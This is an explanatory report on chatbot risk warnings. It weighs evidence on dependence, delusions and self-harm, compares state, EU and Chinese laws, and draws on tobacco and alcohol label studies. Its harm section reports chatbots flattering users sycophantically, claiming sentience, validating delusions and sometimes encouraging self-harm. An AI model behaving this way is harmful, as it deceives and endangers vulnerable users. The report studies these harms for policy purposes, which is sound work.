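# Risk warnings for chatbot users: do they change behaviour or only shift liability?

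## What is a chatbot warning supposed to do?

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are built for this, but many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in the same way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had turned to AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly using general-purpose chatbots. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 percent a year earlier.

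Reports of harm to some chatbot users have led lawmakers and companies to introduce notices. Some state that the chatbot is not a person, some name a danger, and some suggest a break. A notice may lead people to use the chatbot more safely. It may also help the company argue in court that the user knew the risk. Whether a notice makes anyone safer depends on which harm it targets and how that harm occurs.

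### The harms and the evidence for them

Most of the discussion is about four psychological harms: emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people, delusions that the chatbot reinforces, and self-harm. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company and finding it hard to cut back. Researchers have run randomized experiments on dependence, but they have mostly case reports, medical records and chat logs on delusions and self-harm.

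The best-known experiment is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of chatbot (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started.

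The link between time spent chatting and loneliness may not be causal. Participants chose how long to chat, from about one minute a day to almost 28, so something else in their lives may have driven both. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether people would have done better without one. Differences between the randomly assigned groups were small and somewhat mixed. After adjustment for time spent, text users became slightly more dependent than users of either voice, and personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones.

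Kirk and colleagues come closer to showing cause, because they randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot. They altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, so that some versions sought a relationship with the user and others avoided one. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions raised users' sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the relationship-avoiding ones. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version, one additional person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Emotional health did not differ between the groups (estimated effect 0.00 ± 0.05 standard deviations).

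An effect size, often written d or g, is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, meaning that the average person in one group scores higher than about 58 percent of the other. Kirk and colleagues detected one harm to emotional health, from a month of emotional rather than political conversations, with an effect size of 0.06.

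Other research gives reason for caution about the word "addiction". Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies found no proof of true attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction. A chatbot's design can increase attachment, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary users commonly become addicted.

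In real conversations, too, reliance often appears without observable harm. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, read 114 conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They found behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63.2 percent of them and observable harm in 10.5 percent. A warning aimed at everyone who relies on a chatbot would therefore reach many people who show no observable harm.

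The evidence on withdrawal from people is longer-term but observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The associations were weak, and because current chatbot use, human contact and well-being were measured at the same time, isolated people may have turned to the chatbot. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a page on an app maker's website, summarizes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. In that study the influence appeared to run both ways, since chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use.

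Delusions are the most alarming of the four harms and among the hardest to study, because trying to induce them in an experiment would be unethical. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group had collected from people reporting harm to themselves or to someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Because these people had sought out a place to report harm, their accounts cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is.

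*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user whether or not the user is right. About a fifth of those messages presented the chatbot as sentient. The researchers selected these users because harm had occurred, so the logs cannot show how often similar talk leaves people unharmed.

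A Danish team screened the medical records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 for whom chatbot use seemed to have had bad consequences, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that clinicians had mentioned chatbots in the notes of only 126 patients, so the search would have missed anyone whose doctor never asked. The team does not claim to have shown that chatbots caused these consequences. Still, the records support the same conclusion as the logs, and a warning to people with a history of psychosis does not require proof that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people.

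The large figures on self-harm measure distress among users but don't show whether chatbots caused it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people a week, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). Many of them may have been in danger before they opened the app. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots usually acknowledged a user's suicidal feelings but encouraged self-harm in a small number of cases. Lawsuits make stronger allegations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that her 14-year-old son grew deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline life before he died by suicide.

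### Five kinds of notice

People use "warning" loosely for several kinds of message. The example wordings below are invented, except for the crisis referral, which follows an editor's note in Stanford University's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (2025).

| Kind of notice | Sample wording | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Identity notice | "You are talking to an AI, not a person." | Usually at the start |
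| Risk warning | "Some users come to depend on this chatbot and find it hard to cut down." | At sign-up or on screen |
| Periodic reminder | "Reminder: this is still an AI. You have been chatting for three hours." | At set intervals during use |
| Break prompt | "You have been here a while. Is this a good time to stop?" | After a long session |
| Crisis referral | "You can call or text 988 to reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline." | When a message suggests danger |

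An identity notice corrects the mistaken belief that a human is typing, but a different belief may be causing the harm. Morrin and colleagues analysed 102 accounts of delusions, and the most common theme, which appeared in 47, was a belief that the AI was conscious. Someone who believes this already knows they are talking to an AI, so they could agree with the notice and still hold the belief.

A risk warning names a harm, so it is the type of message most like the label on a medicine bottle. A periodic reminder is defined by its timing and can repeat an identity notice or a risk warning. A break prompt suggests an action and need not give any information.

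A crisis referral works only if the system recognizes the crisis. For *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) sent eight language models 840 prompts covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at different levels of severity. The models recommended human help far more often for a mild symptom than for none, but they differed widely in how they responded to worse symptoms. Many AI companions play characters, and referral rates fell substantially when the researchers told the models to do the same, using descriptions of popular Character.AI personas.

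Notices are also distinct from changes to the chatbot itself, which do not require the user to read a notice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how the model replies to people in distress, and reports a 65 to 80 percent reduction in unsatisfactory responses.

### From notice to reduced harm

A warning protects users only if they notice it, understand it, believe it, feel that it applies to them, and act on it. The action must then reduce the harm.

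The table follows 1,000 users at risk of becoming dependent. The probabilities are invented, and each is the share of people passing one step who also pass the next. In case A, every probability is 80 percent. Case B is the same, except that only 30 percent of those who believe the warning think it is about them.

| Step | Users left in case A | Users left in case B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notice the warning | 800 | 800 |
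| Understand it | 640 | 640 |
| Believe it | 512 | 512 |
| Feel that it applies to them | 410 | 154 |
| Act on it | 328 | 123 |
| Suffer less harm as a result | 262 | 98 |

In case A, each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, so no single step looks like a failure, yet the warning helps only about one person in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In case B, it helps one in ten. Making the case B warning impossible to miss would raise the number of people helped from 98 to only 123, whereas persuading twice as many people that it concerned them would raise it to 197.

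Warnings may well fail to convince users that the risk applies to them. Morrin and colleagues recorded a loss of insight, a reduced ability to recognize that one is unwell, in 40.5 percent of their accounts. A person in that state may read a warning about delusions and accept it as good advice, but think it is meant for somebody else. Acting on the warning is a separate difficulty for users who still want to return to the chatbot after they stop enjoying it, as some participants in the trials by Kirk and colleagues did.

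The last step depends on the direction of causation. Cutting down on chatbot use should reduce loneliness if heavy use causes it, but if loneliness causes the heavy use, a user could follow a break prompt and remain just as lonely.

These losses also make a warning's average effect smaller and harder to detect in an experiment. Suppose everyone who completes the chain improves by half a standard deviation, a respectable benefit. Averaged over all 1,000 users, the effect is 0.13 standard deviations in case A and 0.05 in case B. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, a trial would need about 900 people per group in case A and about 6,500 in case B. A trial with a hundred people per group could easily miss the benefit of a warning that helped thousands of users of a popular service.

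### Two hypotheses

The behaviour hypothesis is that people who receive a notice act more safely, and suffer less harm, than similar people who do not. The clearest test would randomly assign users of a working service to see the notice or not, follow them for weeks or months, and measure time spent, dependence, contact with other people and distress. Shorter sessions in the warned group would show that the notice changed behaviour, and lower dependence or distress would show that the change did some good. Better recall of the notice, or a more accurate idea of what a chatbot is, would show only that people had noticed or understood it. If a trial large enough to detect a small effect found the two groups behaving alike, the hypothesis would fail for that notice.

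The liability hypothesis is that a notice moves the cost of an injury from the company to the injured person. It gains support if, in otherwise similar cases, judges dismiss failure-to-warn claims because the company gave a notice, juries assign more of the blame to users who saw one, or companies with notices settle for less. It loses support if such claims go forward despite the notice, or if plaintiffs win just as much by challenging the chatbot's design. The company's motive does not matter in either test, since a firm may add a notice purely out of fear of lawsuits and still help its users.

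The same warning can both change behaviour and shift liability. A break prompt that gets teenagers to log off at midnight may also persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care. A sentence deep in the terms of service may change no one's behaviour and still weaken an injured user's claim. But if the court decides that the sentence was too obscure to count as a warning, that wording won't protect the company either.

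## Which warnings do laws and companies already give?

American states have mostly chosen to require notices that a chatbot is not human. New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025. The New York Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell users, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. This notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though the opening notice is needed only once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The duty covers adults as well as children. The same law requires a crisis referral when the company detects that a user has expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

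In the trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, even the heaviest users averaged less than half an hour a day. Someone with that habit would see New York's opening notice every day but would probably never see the three-hour reminder. A teenager who talked to a companion chatbot for two hours before school and two hours after would also miss the reminder if a break restarts the three-hour count, which Section 1702 leaves unclear.

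California followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, which the governor signed in October. In general, a company must tell users that they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. A company that markets its app as an AI friend may therefore owe adult users no such notice. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always give the notice, and at least every three hours it must remind the minor that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. Anyone who suffers an injury because a company broke these rules can sue.

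The closest SB 243 comes to a risk warning is its requirement that companies disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The law firm ZwillGen reads this as a duty to tell all users, not just children, and notes that the law doesn't specify how or when. A company might comply by showing each user the statement once. A parent who read it would not learn whether the danger was dependence, sexual content or bad advice, or which children should avoid the chatbots.

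### Twelve state laws

By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that three were in force and nine would take effect in 2027. More may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states this year. The table gives each state's position as of September and a rule that sets it apart.

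| State | In force? | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Yes | Notice to all users at the start and every three hours |
| California | Yes | Break reminders for known minors; suitability statement for all users |
| Hawaii | Yes | No exemption for business chatbots |
| Colorado | 2027 | Companies must make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages |
| Connecticut | 2027 | No companion for minors if it could foreseeably engage in listed harmful interactions |
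| Georgia | 2027 | Age estimates where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies them |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Broad coverage of any bot that simulates human conversation |
| Oregon | 2027 | Further help, based on clinical best practice, for users who remain suicidal after a referral |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | No additional duties toward minors |
| Washington | 2027 | Companies must stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user |

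All twelve laws require some form of identity notice, although California requires it for adults only under certain conditions. Some states require the notice only at the start of a conversation, while others require it to be repeated or kept on screen during long conversations, and several set stricter rules for minors. Most of the rules for minors apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, so a child who gives a false birth date may receive the adult version.

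Tobey and colleagues identify four themes across the laws: disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, protection of minors, crisis protocols, and limits on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. None of these is a warning about dependence, delusions or withdrawal from other people. All twelve states require crisis protocols, which address self-harm by directing a user to help after signs of danger appear, rather than by describing the risk in advance.

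New York requires a stronger warning on social media than on AI companions, where the required message is only a reminder that the companion isn't human. Under a law that Gov. Kathy Hochul's Office announced in *NY will require warning labels on social media platforms for young users* (2025), platforms with addictive feeds, autoplay or infinite scroll must display labels about the effects of those features on young users' mental health.

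### From notices to restrictions

In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit talk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). A year later he signed a law that goes well beyond notices. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

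That law, SB 1119, is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The law sets default limits for users under 18 of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or flattering the child excessively. These duties start on July 1, 2027. Under the one-hour limit, a child's session will end before a three-hour reminder would appear.

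SB 1119 keeps some notices. Companies must tell children that they are dealing with an AI, repeat this during long interactions, provide usage reminders, and make disclosures that a child is likely to notice and understand. By January 2028, they must also test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. These rules cover noticing and understanding, the first two steps between a notice and reduced harm, but a company could pass the test without showing that any child used the chatbot differently.

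The June 2026 version of the bill came closer to a risk warning than the signed law does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists "age-appropriate risks prompts" among that version's safeguards, but the phrase is not in the signed law. A company may still mention risks in its disclosures to children, but the law does not require it to.

The changeover may also leave companies in California with no explicit duty to give children periodic reminders during the first half of 2027. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's notices to known minors. California laws usually take effect on January 1 of the year after signing, and the bill sets no later date for the deletion, but the replacement duties don't begin until July. The statement about suitability for minors stays in force throughout.

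New York took a similar approach on October 28, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B. The New York Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to minors. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions, or imply that it has a personal relationship with them. It also may not flatter them, ask unprompted questions about their feelings, or draw on personal information they shared more than twelve hours earlier. A company must use an approved method to confirm that a user is not a minor before it turns these features on, so adults who have not proved their age will also get the restricted version. The law's definition of a chatbot is broad enough to cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

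The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and it keeps the three-hour notice. The restrictions, unlike an identity notice, address the mistaken belief that the software itself has feelings.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). For example, a chatbot that congratulates a student on a good essay might be flattering them or giving accurate feedback. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) advises lawmakers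 not to rely on warning labels to teach users about harms, regulate time limits or treat sycophancy as a scapegoat. Ambrose prefers parental controls, digital literacy and narrower safeguards.

### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act also relies on the identity notice. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. As in California, there is an exception for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Article 50 requires no reminder after the first notice and no statement about psychological harm.

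In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed more active warnings in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. Providers would show pop-up messages reminding users that they were talking to an AI. These would appear at first use, at a new login, and when the system detected signs of excessive dependence. Providers would also prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

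The dependence trigger in the Chinese draft would time the message to the user's condition, so a person who became dependent through many short conversations could receive it without reaching the two-hour mark. Detecting dependence is difficult, however, because many of the conversations in which Nguyen and colleagues found signs of reliance showed no observable harm.

### What companies show

Companies were posting notices before these laws took effect. Character.AI has used a line in its chats to tell users that the character is an AI chatbot, not a real person, and that they should treat everything it says as fiction. For characters presented as psychologists, therapists or doctors, the company added a warning against relying on them for professional advice. In November 2025, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

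Character.AI's disclaimer goes further than an identity notice by also warning users not to trust the content, but it doesn't mention how the relationship might affect them. Someone can treat a character's words as fiction and still grow attached to the character, much as readers do with novels. The persona may also contradict the disclaimer by insisting, a few lines above it, that it is real. Washington's ban on chatbots that claim to be human addresses that contradiction directly.

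General assistants carry a shorter warning, which is about accuracy. In 2025, ChatGPT displayed a notice under its message box that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude had similar wording. Such a warning is useful to someone looking up a tax rule, but it is little help to someone who turns to the chatbot every night because they are lonely.

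Warnings in chatbots' answers have become much rarer, at least in medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions). They searched the outputs for disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor. The share of outputs with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025 for the written questions, and from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025 for the images.

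The researchers counted disclaimers but did not test whether anyone followed them, so the decline cannot show that patients became less safe. Newer models also make fewer medical errors, so there is less reason to attach a caution to every reply. Still, a disclaimer within an answer is more specific and appears when a user might act on the advice, while the line under the message box is the same for a recipe and a chest X-ray. Disclaimers within answers had almost vanished by 2025, and no law required companies to keep them.

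### What the First Amendment allows

An American state requiring a true risk warning would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Courts normally demand a strong justification for compelled speech. They are more lenient with some commercial disclosures, under a test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In that case, a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the ad to add that those clients might still have to pay the costs of the case.

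A required statement qualifies for the lenient test only if it is purely factual, uncontroversial and about the product or service on offer. The state then has to show that the statement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and that it isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. If the statement does not qualify, the state usually faces at least intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to prove that the requirement directly advances a substantial public interest and burdens no more speech than necessary.

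An identity notice should pass the lenient test easily, since nobody disputes that ChatGPT is an AI. Health warnings are harder to defend, and the federal appeals court that covers California has ruled both ways on them. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the court refused to block a notice telling phone buyers that carrying a phone in certain ways might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allowed. The notice summarized federal guidance, and the judges considered it literally true. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the same court rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. An international agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. The court held that California could not make companies endorse one side of an unresolved scientific dispute, even in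 carefully qualified words.

Courts have applied similar reasoning to warnings about online products. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked Texas from requiring pornography sites to display health warnings, one of which described pornography as potentially addictive. The Supreme Court later upheld the state's age checks but did not review the ruling on warnings. In November 2025, in *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a federal judge in Colorado temporarily blocked a law that would have made social media platforms show young users messages about how social media affects their health and developing brains. The judge found that NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, was likely to win its claim that the law unconstitutionally compelled speech. The preliminary ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, but a state defending a chatbot warning would face the same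 objection.

The evidence on chatbots is newer than the evidence on social media and just as open to dispute. A required statement that AI companions cause addiction would be very hard to defend, because the review that Dolan describes found no proof of a distinct behavioural addiction. A milder sentence, such as "Some users have reported delusions after long conversations", would be accurate. But a company could argue that it implies an unproven causal link, and under the glyphosate ruling, literal truth may not be enough. California's statement that companions "may not be suitable for some minors" is harder to contradict because it makes such a weak claim, though a company could object that suitability is a matter of opinion. States will need more evidence to defend warnings that give users more detail about a particular danger.

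Companies can still warn their users voluntarily, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private firms. Whether warnings change behaviour has some legal relevance, though, because a state that has to meet intermediate scrutiny must show that its warning directly advances the protection of users. A judge may reasonably ask for evidence that people who see the warning act on it.

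## Have warning labels changed behaviour on other products?

A state defending a chatbot warning in court could draw on more than forty years of research on warnings for other products. Meta-analyses, which pool results from earlier studies, cover much of it. In 2004 Argo and Main combined 72 results from 39 papers and sorted them by outcome: attention, comprehension, recall, judgment and compliance. A feature that improved one outcome often had no effect on another. Vivid labels and labels on the product itself attracted more attention, according to Andrews (2011) in *Warnings and Disclosures*, but none of the features Argo and Main examined affected comprehension. Compliance depended on how familiar people were with the product and how burdensome it was to comply.

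Purmehdi (2016), in *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives*, expanded the pool to 243 results from 66 papers, with 33,243 participants. Purmehdi and three co-authors published the analysis in a journal as *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017). They separated safe-use labels, such as an instruction to wear gloves when handling a chemical, from labels that aim to make people use less of a product or stop, as those on cigarettes and alcohol usually do. The table gives the average correlation between labels and each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

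| Outcome | Safe-use labels | Labels about cutting down or stopping |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Judgment, such as belief in the danger | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The two kinds of label differed clearly only in their effect on behaviour, which, converted to d, was about 0.85 for safe-use labels and 0.37 for the others. Purmehdi suggests several reasons. A chemical burn is immediate, while cancer is distant and uncertain. Someone told to wear gloves can carry on with the job, but a smoker who complies has to give up the product. Smokers may also take an anti-smoking label as personal criticism and defend the habit.

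A warning that users may become dependent on an AI companion is like a cigarette label. The harm develops slowly, many users will never experience it, and the remedy is to spend less time on something they enjoy. ChatGPT's reminder to check important information is more like a safe-use label, since a user can follow it and keep chatting. The stronger results for safe-use labels are therefore a poor guide to how well a dependence warning would work.

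Even the lower figure for behaviour may be too optimistic, because Purmehdi counted intentions to buy or smoke as behaviour, along with actual compliance. Across all outcomes, the average correlation was 0.32 in experiments that had a control group without a warning, but 0.14 in surveys. Three tests showed no sign that journals had favoured studies with positive results. But 104 of the 243 results concerned cigarettes, so the averages depend heavily on a product whose dangers were already well known.

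### Cigarettes

The United States began requiring text warnings on cigarette packs in 1966, and tobacco companies later used those warnings as a defence in court. Congress voted in 2009 to add pictures. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled against the nine images the Food and Drug Administration had proposed, and said the agency had "not provided a shred of evidence" that such warnings reduce smoking.

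*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina to text or pictorial warnings. The text warnings were the existing ones on the side of the pack. The pictorial warnings showed a health harm, with text, and covered the top half of the front and back. Each week for four weeks, the smokers brought in about eight days' worth of cigarettes, and staff stuck the labels on the packs. A pack-a-day smoker might see the label 600 times in a month.

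In the picture group, 40 percent tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34 percent in the text group. By the end, 5.7 percent of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8 percent of the text group. For about every 17 smokers who got the pictures, there was one extra quit attempt, and for about every 53, one extra person had stopped smoking for at least a week. The difference in quit attempts is a d of roughly 0.14, which is well below the meta-analysis average and close to the 0.13 in the invented case A earlier. Detecting a difference this small took a trial of this size.

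Researchers concluded in a follow-up analysis that the pictures changed behaviour because they were upsetting and memorable, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior*. The picture group felt more fear and disgust, thought more about the warning and talked about it more often, 1.8 times a week compared with 1.2. The pictures did not convince smokers that cigarettes were more dangerous, as both groups rated their chance of harm at 3.4 out of 5.

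Smokers reported their own quit attempts, and those who volunteered may have been more interested in quitting than most smokers. The pictorial labels were also larger and more prominent, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the pictures from that of size and position. It also had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the text warnings helped. Most chatbot notices are more like the text warnings than the pictorial ones.

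A later trial was less encouraging. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, studied 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, the participants bought cigarettes in packs with graphic Australian warnings, in plain packs without branding or in ordinary American packs. Compared with those who had ordinary packs, smokers with graphic packs thought more about quitting (by about half a standard deviation) and had a lower opinion of their cigarettes, but they smoked about as much. By the end, 5.5 percent of them had gone 30 days without a cigarette, compared with 4.7 percent of those with ordinary packs. Saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, also showed no difference.

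The San Diego trial does not refute Brewer and colleagues. Reliably detecting the difference they found in week-long quitting would take about 2,000 people per group, and the San Diego trial had fewer than 130. Many participants also bought a large share of their cigarettes elsewhere. The trials could both be right if graphic warnings mostly prompt smokers who already want to quit, and the same difference between users could matter for chatbots. Still, the San Diego warnings changed what people thought without detectably changing what they did. National comparisons are also inconclusive. Strong and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which smoking fell with graphic labels and an analysis of 60 countries that found no association.

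### Alcohol

Since 1989, alcoholic drinks in the United States have carried a label that warns in small print about pregnancy, driving and unspecified "health problems". Surveys found that people noticed it. According to Andrews, pregnant women who were light drinkers had cut down by a small but statistically significant amount six months after the label appeared. Frequent drinkers tended to know about the label but found it less believable than other people did. There is little evidence that drinking changed in the population as a whole.

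Researchers tested a much bolder set of labels in Whitehorse, the capital of Yukon in northern Canada, where one government-run shop sells almost all takeaway alcohol. The shop had used a small label about pregnancy since 1991. *The Effects of Alcohol Warning Labels on Population Alcohol Consumption* (Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues, 2020) describes the replacements as bright yellow and red and more than twice the size. One stated that alcohol can cause cancer, including breast and colon cancer. Another gave Canada's guidelines for low-risk drinking, and a third showed the number of standard drinks in the container.

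Bottles with the cancer and guideline labels went on sale on November 20, 2017. The labelling stopped a month later because alcohol industry groups had complained that the labels defamed their products. The University of Victoria's *Alcohol industry interference with warning label research* reports that the groups denied or played down the link with cancer and claimed that the Yukon government could be held liable for asserting it. Fear of liability often gives a company a reason to add a warning, but here the industry used it to argue for removing one. The guideline labels returned in April 2018 and the standard-drink labels first appeared in May, but the cancer label never returned.

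Zhao and colleagues compared alcohol sales per person in Whitehorse with earlier sales there and with sales in nearby areas that kept their old labels. They estimated that sales fell by 6.3 percent over the whole intervention. The table shows the estimates for each period and for the months after the intervention ended.

| Period | Labels staff were adding | Estimated change in sales |
|---|---|---:|
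| November–December 2017 | Cancer warning, drinking guidelines | −2.3% |
| January–March 2018 | No new labels | −4.2% |
| April–July 2018 | Drinking guidelines, standard drinks | −11.4% |
| August–December 2018 | Old pregnancy label | −11.9% |

Some features of the data suggest that the labels caused the fall in sales. Sales in rural Yukon did not fall. Sales of the few products without the new labels rose by 6.9 percent, perhaps because some customers were avoiding the warnings. These products were such a small part of the market that the increase came to less than a tenth of a drink per person each month, compared with a fall of about three drinks for labelled products.

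Sales fell least while staff were applying the cancer warning and most after the new labels had stopped, which is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effect built up as the messages changed, and that heavy media coverage of the dispute reinforced them. But only one town received the labels, so some other local change could have contributed. The study provides reasonable evidence that a varied, highly visible set of labels reduces sales, but very little that the cancer warning does so on its own.

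The evidence on knowledge is a little more direct. A 2022 review, *Alcohol Health Warning Labels*, reports that knowledge of the cancer risk rose in Whitehorse, and that people who remembered the cancer message had 2.3 times the odds of knowing that alcohol can cause cancer. Some of them may have remembered the message because they already knew about the risk. A randomized trial would settle more of these questions. *Impacts of alcohol health warning labels in a real-world setting* (Kokole, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for one among supermarket customers in Barcelona.

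### Social media

Of these products, social media is the most similar to chatbots but has the weakest evidence on behaviour. In 2024 Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General, called for health warnings on social media. Tech Policy Press' *State mandated social media warning labels open new front* reports that he cited research on tobacco labels and a survey in which 76 percent of respondents said they would limit or monitor their children's use if the Surgeon General issued a warning. Parents who say they would act may not, and a warning to parents works differently from one that interrupts a teenager.

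Four states have since passed laws requiring such labels, according to Stanford University (2026). Minnesota was the first. The Minnesota Department of Health (2026) sets the wording, which cites "some studies" linking too much social media use to anxiety, depression and harm to diet, sleep and body image. The label ends with the 988 crisis line and does not specify how much use is too much.

In September 2026 a Stanford team published an online experiment with about 1,000 teenagers and young adults. According to the trial's registry entry, *Reactions to social media warning labels among teens and young adults*, each participant was to view and rate messages on nine topics. Seven were possible mandatory warnings, covering depression and anxiety, body image, addiction, sleep, harm to children's mental health, the lack of proof that social media is safe, and California's proposed text. The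 eighth resembled a message that TikTok shows its users, and the ninth was a control.

Participants rated social media health warnings as more discouraging than the platforms' own screen-time nudges, according to ScholarPeer's *Social Media Warnings Outdo Platforms' Own Screen-Time Nudges* (2026). The warnings also increased knowledge of the risks, Stanford University reports. If the same is true of chatbots, a warning about a specific harm would discourage use more than a prompt to consider taking a break.

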